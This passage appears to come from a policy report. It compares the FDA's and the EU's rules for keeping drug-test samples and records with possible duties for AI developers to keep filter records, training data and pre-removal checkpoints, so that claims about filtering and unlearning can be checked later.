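Once investigators started asking for samples, companies switched those too. The Pink Sheet's *Bolar Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted* reports that a former PharmaKinetics executive pleaded guilty to letting two Bolar executives swap the samples at the laboratory just before an FDA visit in June 1989. The next month, an FDA investigator asked another manufacturer, Par, for a sample from its equivalence test and received one from current production instead (Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24*). By September,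 five firms were publicly suspected of switching drugs, though the FDA had confirmed only two cases (the Pink Sheet's *Superpharm Bio Sample Switch Alleged*).

### Why the laboratory keeps the samples

The FDA requires whoever runs a bioavailability or bioequivalence test to keep samples of both the new product and the product it was compared with (21 CFR 320.38 and 320.63). It issued an interim rule in November 1990 and the final version in April 1993, and gave its reasons in *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993).

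One commenter argued that the manufacturer should store the samples, and another warned that some universities and clinics had no suitable space. The FDA refused to give manufacturers custody because they could substitute or alter the samples. It let laboratories hire an outside storage company and suggested that hospitals store the samples in their pharmacies.

The manufacturer sends a single supply, and the laboratory picks some containers at random to store and uses the rest in the test. If the manufacturer chose the containers, it could label brand-name capsules for the volunteers and its own capsules for storage.

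Laboratories must keep the samples for at least five years after the FDA approves the drug, or after the study ends if the FDA never approves it. Commenters pointed out that laboratories could have to keep a generic's samples for six to eight years, by which time many drugs would have deteriorated. The FDA replied that an expired tablet can still be identified by its fillers, binders and other inactive ingredients, which usually differ between manufacturers.

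The rule requires keeping enough of each product to repeat all the manufacturer's release tests (the checks on a batch before sale) five times. In 1993 the FDA considered this enough even to repeat the study on volunteers. Under its *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024), the FDA generally accepts much less, because newer methods can identify a drug from smaller amounts. For studies on people, the minimum is 30 single-dose units, such as tablets, or three multi-dose units of each product across all testing sites, with at least one from every shipment. For equivalence studies without volunteers, the minimum applies to each batch. Thirty tablets are plenty to detect a substitution, but they would supply only 30 volunteers in a repeat study with one tablet per dose.

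Compliance is still poor more than 30 years later. FDA inspectors often find no samples at the testing site, in many cases because the laboratory has sent them back to the manufacturer. Some doctors who run studies in their own clinics wrongly assume the rule does not apply to them. The FDA may disregard all the data from a site that kept no samples, which can force the company to repeat the study. It can also refuse or withdraw approval if a company or laboratory will not hand over samples. The FDA does not need to prove that anyone meant to hide evidence, whereas a US court needs proof of intent before imposing the harsher penalties under Rule 37(e).

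### Samples and records of marketed batches

A separate rule, section 211.170 in the current eCFR, requires the manufacturer to keep a sample of every batch of a finished drug until one year after the expiry date. The sample must normally be at least twice the amount needed for the required tests. The manufacturer must also look at samples from representative batches at least once a year for signs of deterioration. If patients later report that a tablet is not working, the manufacturer or an inspector can test unused tablets from the same batch.

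The manufacturer holds these samples, so they offer less protection against fraud. But an investigator who has both kinds of sample can compare the drug the laboratory tested with the drug the company sold.

The main US periods, with the EU rule for clinical trials in the last row, are:

| Material | Minimum period | Holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both products from an equivalence test | 5 years after approval, or after the study ends if there is no approval | Organisation that ran the test |
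| Sample of each marketed batch | 1 year after the batch expires | Manufacturer |
| Sample of each lot of active ingredient | 1 year after the last batch containing it expires | Manufacturer |
| Production and control records of a batch | 1 year after the batch expires | Manufacturer |
| Records, raw data and specimens from laboratory safety studies | The shortest that applies: 2 years after approval, 5 years after submission to the FDA, or 2 years after the end of a study never submitted | Archive of the laboratory or its contractor |
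| Master file of an EU clinical trial | 25 years after the trial ends | Sponsor and investigator |

Radioactive drugs have shorter periods for samples, and some over-the-counter drugs without an expiry date have a period of three years from distribution.

Batch records have to identify every lot of ingredient used, so a manufacturer that discovers a contaminated lot can find all the affected tablets. The records also give the actual yield as a percentage of the theoretical yield. For example, 100 kilograms of powder should make 200,000 tablets of 500 milligrams each. If only 180,000 come out, the yield is 90%, and the manufacturer has to investigate if that is below the permitted minimum. Adding up the document counts in a filtering log is the same kind of check.

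Drug manufacturers must record what they did with rejected ingredients, but this rule does not require them to keep the ingredients. That is sensible for a contaminated powder, but a similar rule for AI would let developers discard the training data they rejected.

### Laboratory studies and clinical trials

Before a company tests a new drug on people, laboratories study its safety in animals and cells. Section 58.195 requires them to archive the specimens as well as the raw data. But fragile specimens, such as certain preserved tissues, need to be kept "only as long as the quality of the preparation affords evaluation", according to FindLaw's copy of the rule.

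That exception would be risky for AI, because a developer could let the software for an old checkpoint become obsolete and then claim that nobody can evaluate the file. The FDA's reasoning about expired tablets is a better guide, since an old checkpoint can still be useful for simpler tests after exact retraining becomes impossible.

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, Regulation (EU) No 536/2014, requires much longer retention. The sponsor and the investigator must each keep their part of the trial master file, which contains the trial's essential documents, for at least 25 years after the trial ends. Under the previous rules the minimum was five years. The file must remain complete and legible throughout, and any change to it must be traceable. If ownership of the file is transferred, the new owner takes over the duty to keep it.

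The file can include personal data, such as the investigator's list linking participants' names to their code numbers. EU legislators have therefore already accepted that some personal data should be kept for decades so that inspectors can check safety claims. But participants agreed to join the trial, and the regulation lets sponsors keep using data collected before someone withdraws. A 25-year duty to keep a whole training corpus would be much harder to justify without that consent.

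### The boxes in Houston

Inspectors cannot detect every fraud by testing retained tablets. Cetero, which tested drugs for manufacturers, measured drug levels in volunteers' blood at a laboratory in Houston. When FDA inspectors went there in 2010, they relied on boxes of the laboratory's own records. One inspector recalled that a manager told them, "You got us," and admitted that much of the work was fraudulent, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*.

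The FDA wrote in 2011 that Cetero's records named technicians as doing work on about 1,900 occasions when they were not at the site. It concluded that studies from April 2005 to August 2009 might be worthless. About 100 drugs, 81 of them generics, had won approval at least partly because of Cetero's tests. The FDA told manufacturers that they might have to repeat or confirm the tests, but left the drugs on the market in the meantime.

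Reserve tablets would have passed inspection here, because the volunteers could have taken the right drug and the false data came from the measurements afterwards. An AI developer could similarly keep the correct pre-removal checkpoint and still invent the test scores in its report. A verifier could detect this by running the test again, but would need the developer's original logs to find out who changed the scores and when.

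### Original data and audit trails

The FDA's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, date from 1997. They require a computer-generated audit trail that records when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change may not hide the earlier value, and the company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record.

Section 211.194 also requires laboratories to keep complete data from all the tests needed to show that a drug meets its specifications, including graphs and calculations. A company that tests a batch three times cannot keep only the result that passed. AI developers can be selective in a similar way. If a company tried five versions of an unlearning method and reported only the best score, the other four scores would help a verifier judge whether that result was partly luck.

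Under FDA guidance from 2018, a printout may be an adequate record for a simple instrument such as a balance, which gives a single number. It is not adequate for a chromatograph, which separates the substances in a sample and draws a curve with a peak for each one. The analyst decides where each peak begins and ends, which affects the result, so inspectors need the electronic file to redo the calculation with different settings. Setting a filter classifier's threshold involves the same kind of judgement, so a printed list of removed documents would be a poor substitute for the scores and the classifier.

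### The draft EU rules on AI in drug factories

European drug regulators are writing rules for AI models used to make medicines, such as a camera system that rejects cracked vials. The European Commission drafted the rules, *Annex 22*, with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of national inspectorates. The draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use large language models or other generative AI where an error could directly affect patients, product quality or the reliability of data.

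Clause 7.4 of Annex 22 would make manufacturers keep "the actual test data, and where relevant, physical test objects", along with the test documents and the records of who had access to the data. The company with the vial camera would have to keep its test images and possibly the vials. An inspector could then run the model on the same images, or check whether a vial labelled as sound was cracked.

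Draft Annex 22 has no clause on keeping the training data. This is understandable for a camera that checks vials for cracks, because what matters is how many cracked vials it misses, and an inspector can measure that without knowing how the model was trained. But the draft also requires that test data not be used in training, which is harder to check without the training data. The most direct way to check this years later would be to compare the two datasets, but the inspector might have only the access records. A verifier also needs the training data to check a developer's claim that it kept virology papers out of a corpus.

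Manufacturers cannot rely on the draft yet. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, it had drawn about 1,300 comments and was still a consultation text on 4 November 2026. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting at the agency, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft's ban on generative AI may change, since EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* describes support among those consulted for potentially allowing it.

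### How a checkpoint differs from a tablet

The pre-removal checkpoint is most like the brand-name drug in an equivalence test, and the released model is like the generic, because the verifier compares the released model with the checkpoint. A verifier who has both can repeat the comparison behind an unlearning claim, just as the FDA wanted to be able to repeat an equivalence study.

The FDA made an exception for some comparison products, such as an oral solution that the laboratory mixes for the study, because the laboratory could mix a fresh one later. The same reasoning could excuse a developer from keeping a rejected set that it can regenerate, but not a pre-removal checkpoint.

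An independent holder would be useful for AI models too, and could be an escrow agent, a third party that stores files under agreed conditions. But while a drug laboratory can set aside some of the tablets it tests, an AI evaluator often has only an interface for sending questions, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and so has no copy of the model to store. The developer would have to deposit the weights separately, and someone would need to confirm that they were the ones the evaluator had tested.

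Some of this is easier for AI models because checkpoints can be copied. A developer can deposit a complete checkpoint and still have its own, and a hash commitment would reveal a later swap like the one at PharmaKinetics. But a thief could also copy a stolen checkpoint, which makes storing one more dangerous than storing 30 blood pressure capsules in a hospital pharmacy.

Thirty tablets can also represent a batch of a million because the manufacturer tries to make them all alike. A small part of a checkpoint cannot represent the rest, since the model does not work without the other weights.

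The FDA has more leverage than most AI regulators because a company needs its approval to sell a new drug. If the samples from a study are missing, the agency can ignore the study and wait for a better one. The EU AI Act and the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so millions of people may already be using a model by the time a regulator asks for a missing checkpoint.

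Drug batches also have expiry dates, which give the retention period a natural end. If a tablet expires in January 2030, the manufacturer can discard the reserve sample a year later, when few patients should still be taking that batch. An open-weight model has no expiry date, and people may still be running copies of it long after any fixed retention period ends.

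## What would a retention duty made for AI models specify?

A retention duty made for AI models would have to specify which files developers must keep, for which models and for how long, who should hold the files, and what happens if one is missing. None of the main proposals settles all of this, because researchers have written more about logging and auditing than about retention. But most of the possible answers are already in those proposals, in what some developers do voluntarily, or in the older rules for finance and medicine.

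### Proposals for logs and audits

The ledger that Ojewale and colleagues propose would record people's decisions as well as technical events. For example, if a manager exempted a set of licensed journals from the biology filter to meet a deadline, the ledger would record the manager's name, the reason, the date and any conditions.

The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues, a small Python program, logs each dataset's origin, version, number of rows and preprocessing, and can add a hash of the contents. It also logs each checkpoint that the training software saves, so a verifier could learn that a pre-removal checkpoint once existed even if the developer had deleted it. But the ledger needs only a "high-level" account of the filtering, which might leave out the threshold. They don't specify how long developers should keep the logs.

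*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits at four levels of assurance. At each level, the auditor can also see everything available at the levels below.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see of training | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several checkpoints or versions, through an interface; the company's written statements about training | $300,000 to $600,000 |
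| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs; parts of the training data | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models' weights; the training data; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of their origin | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs from all the company's computers; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

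They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Neither level gives the auditor the full training corpus. If the company chooses which parts of the training data the auditor sees at level 2, it could leave out the sources it filtered badly. Their list of records that auditors might need, which they do not present as complete, includes checkpoint histories, test questions and scoring rules, but not filter classifiers or the documents a filter removed.

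Brundage and colleagues also want a second auditor with the same access to be able to reproduce the main steps of an audit. Years later, that is possible only if the developer has kept the files.

The US standards agency, NIST, comes closer to asking for the artefacts themselves. In its voluntary guidance, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), it recommends that developers archive the necessary files for each release, document the entire training process, and track versions of the tools that collect and preprocess data, which would probably include a filter's code.

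However, NIST gives archiving a low priority, meaning it is useful but generally no more important than most other tasks. Tracking where training data came from has medium priority, as does providing hashes of a model and its components. NIST asks developers only to "consider" storing the training data for future reference, "if feasible". The guidance covers only cybersecurity risks. NIST's reason for looking at old data is that it can reveal the cause of a vulnerability, for example if an attacker planted documents in the corpus. A verifier could use the same archive to look for virology papers.

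### What developers already keep and show

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* calls this "a small and low-cost first step". The reasons it gives include research on old models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests, but not audits. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

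Anthropic's promise would not normally cover a checkpoint from before the unlearning step, because developers rarely release one. It might cover such a checkpoint if staff had used it heavily before that step. The promise does not mention training data or filters, and it would end if Anthropic went out of business.

Some open projects go much further. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. As Ojewale and colleagues note, OLMo's documentation also describes the corpus's makeup and filtering in considerable detail. Anyone can copy these files, so their survival doesn't depend on the institute alone. But nobody has to keep a copy, and a project may have to take files down after a copyright or privacy complaint.

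Commercial developers have started to show more of their records to evaluators who work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have equipment, workspace and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information among the commercially sensitive material that the company cannot publish. Outsiders who want to know how Anthropic's filters work may therefore have to rely on evaluators like these.

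OpenAI's assessors can see checkpoints, source code and training data if they need them for their assessment, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI will give the team selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Another nonprofit will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

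This is a big improvement on June, when METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol only through an interface and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results. But many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The assessments are also mainly about alignment and monitoring, so they may never cover a biology filter.

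Evaluators with good access still need records. Under one of OpenAI's conditions, Apollo's team may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the filter had skipped some journals and OpenAI declined to confirm this, the team would need the filter's logs or the corpus to verify this and publish it.

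### Which files, and for which models?

A rule could list each file developers have to keep, so they would know exactly what to do, unlike brokers, who have argued for decades about which messages concern their "business as such". But a list goes out of date. A rule that named only "removed documents" would miss the mask in Rathi and Radford's method, which leaves the text in place but skips parts of it in training. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem by requiring developers to keep enough detail for a third party to repeat a test.

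The case for mandatory retention is strongest for the filter version and the pre-removal checkpoint, which are nearly free to store and very hard to rebuild. It is weakest for the raw corpus, which accounts for more than half of the storage cost and contains the most personal data, though a verifier needs it to repeat the filtering exactly. There is a serious argument against always keeping the checkpoint, however. If a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, the responsible choice might be to destroy every copy so that nobody could steal one.

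The duty could cover only models whose developers publicly claim to have removed something from the training data. Rule 204-2 works this way for investment advisers, who must keep records supporting their returns only if they advertise them. A developer could then make a filtering claim, and benefit from it commercially, only if it had kept the evidence.

A developer can escape the duty by saying nothing or something too vague to check. Brundage and colleagues see the same problem with audits, because verifying a company's claims achieves little if the claims are trivial. They would therefore have auditors also apply outside standards, and they note that transparency laws can ensure auditors have something meaningful to check.

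If the duty covered every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations, developers could not avoid it by saying nothing about their filtering. But it would also burden developers that never filtered anything, and would miss specialised biology models such as Evo 2, which need far less computation. A duty that applied to developers that make claims about their filtering would cover Evo 2, because its developers have said which viruses they excluded.

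### How long should developers keep the files?

Suppose a company releases a filtered model in 2027, advertises the filtering until 2029 and withdraws the model in 2031. The retention period would end on very different dates depending on which existing rule or practice lawmakers copied:

| Model for the rule | Period | Keep until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, redacted information | 5 years from publication | 2032 |
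| Rule 204-2 | 5 years from the end of the year of the last claim | End of 2034 |
| SB 1047 | While the model is available, plus 5 years | 2036 |
| EU Code of Practice | 10 years from market placement | 2037 |
| Anthropic's promise on weights | Life of the company | No fixed date |

A retention period that starts at release is the easiest to plan for, but it can end while people are still using the model. SB 1047's approach solves this for closed models, but for open-weight models the duty could last forever.

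A long retention period also allows repeated audits. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when a system changes significantly, and the next auditor may need the earlier files to see what changed. But over time, keeping personal data becomes harder to justify, and old training software becomes harder to run.

### Who should hold them, and in what form?

Leaving the files with the developer is cheapest and creates the fewest copies that could be stolen. But it also lets the party with the most to hide control the evidence. US drug rules avoid this by requiring the testing laboratory to keep the samples. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for logs, in which a neutral party could run one ledger for several organisations.

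An escrow agent would have to be independent, which is difficult when there are only a few frontier developers to serve. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem for auditors. They doubt that AI auditors could stay below the limits used in other fields, where getting more than 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client can count as a threat to an auditor's independence.

A government archive would outlast any company, and no developer could quietly delete it. But it would be an attractive target for hackers, and a future government might misuse it. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors over government ones partly because spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. That is also a good reason not to give a government the only copy. Somebody has to confirm that the files are complete no matter who holds them, for example with a signed inventory like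 the one Midjourney had to provide.

Hashes can reduce how much data the holder needs to keep. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, a developer could publish a signed reference to a ledger entry, with the hash of a file but not its contents. The reference would be useless if the developer later deleted the file.

A random sample preserves some of the contents and holds much less personal data than a full copy. But the documents are chosen in advance, so a verifier in 2034 with a much better classifier could apply it only to the few thousand in the sample.

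### What should happen if a record is missing?

Fines are simple and can be large, like those Wall Street firms paid for failing to keep text messages. But they depend on a regulator that still wants to enforce the rule years later, and a developer might prefer a fine to revealing that its filter had failed.

An adverse presumption removes that temptation, because the regulator or court assumes the missing file was unfavourable to the developer. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite financial auditing standards as precedent. They also want a fair way to settle disputes, which matters for missing files too, because a developer whose disk failed is in a different position from one that deleted a filter after a complaint.

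The mildest penalty is that the developer loses the right to make the claim. The FDA does something similar when it disregards a drug study because the laboratory kept no samples. This fits the failure, because a claim nobody can check is worth little. But the penalty has no effect once the developer has stopped making the claim.

### Objections and replies

Developers can reasonably object that a rule covering only those who filter training data or make claims about filtering could discourage filtering, since a competitor that did neither would have no files to keep. Storing the most useful files costs almost nothing, so this effect should be small unless the rule also requires developers to keep a full corpus and maintain expensive security.

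Developers would also worry that inspectors might leak trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a small separate team examines the other side's confidential information in an isolated environment. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

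Lawyers might still advise companies to delete old records, because those records can help people who sue. But Brundage and colleagues note that good audit evidence could also clear a company that had behaved responsibly.

Privacy advocates have a stronger case against keeping whole corpora. Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimising personal data even in logs and recording metadata rather than raw text where possible, and they warn that logs could be used to monitor workers and users. Metadata is not enough to judge whether a filter removed the right papers, so some text has to be kept. Samples and a filter classifier would expose far fewer people than a full web crawl, but a checkpoint would need tight security because it may have memorised personal details.

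For open-source projects, the main worry is the fixed cost of a vault, staff and audits. A level 1 audit alone could cost more than half as much as the computing for O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. A rule could let these projects comply by publishing their files, as OLMo's developers already do, and a public institution could store any files too dangerous to publish. Exempting these projects completely would be hard to justify, because nobody can recall open weights if a filtering claim turns out to be false.

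Volunteers who fine-tune another developer's model fear having to produce training data they never had. NIST suggests that organisations that build on each other's work agree on who is responsible for each task. There may be no such agreement when a model is free to download, so the rule itself would have to divide the retention duty between the developer and the volunteers.

### One model under a light and a strict rule

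Suppose the imaginary company from earlier, which filtered virus research out of its corpus and then used unlearning, has a model with the same dates as the example above and the same size as the model in the storage estimate.

| | Light rule | Strict rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies because | The company advertised the removal | The model is above the computation threshold |
| Files | Ledger, hashes, filter version, document scores, random samples of removed and retained text, released model, pre-removal checkpoint | All of these, plus the raw corpus, final corpus, rejected set and 100 checkpoints |
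| Holder | Company | Company and escrow agent |
| Keep until | End of 2034 | 2041, ten years after withdrawal |
| If a file is missing | Company must stop making the claim | Fine and adverse presumption |
| Storage cost at 2026 prices | About $150 | About $530,000 for two copies |

In 2033 a former engineer reveals that the filter never processed the company's licensed journals. Under the light rule, a verifier can check this quickly, because the score file should have no entries for those journals. The ledger lists the journals, so the verifier can get copies from the publishers and run the old filter on them to estimate how many dangerous papers it would have caught. That estimate would take months and might miss articles that the company had under a special licence.

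Under the strict rule, the verifier can search the journals in the final corpus straight away. Intermediate checkpoints may show whether the model's virology scores rose when those journals entered training. The verifier can also train one small model with the journals and one without to estimate how much difference the journals made.

Checking the unlearning claim depends mostly on one file, the pre-removal checkpoint. If it survives, the verifier can test it against the released model equally well under either rule. If the company's only copy was on a drive that failed in 2030, the light rule's penalty is useless, because the company stopped advertising the removal in 2029. Under the strict rule, the escrow agent still has a copy.

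The strict rule has drawbacks besides the cost of storage. Two organisations would hold a collection of virus papers and a more dangerous version of the model until 2041, along with the personal data of millions of people who never agreed to this. A court could well find it disproportionate to keep the full corpus.

Under the light rule, the pre-removal checkpoint would have survived the drive failure if the company had also deposited a copy with an escrow agent. Storing that second copy until the end of 2034 would cost less than $100, although the agent would charge much more to keep it secure. The deposit would not help if the engineer came forward in 2035, after the retention period ended.
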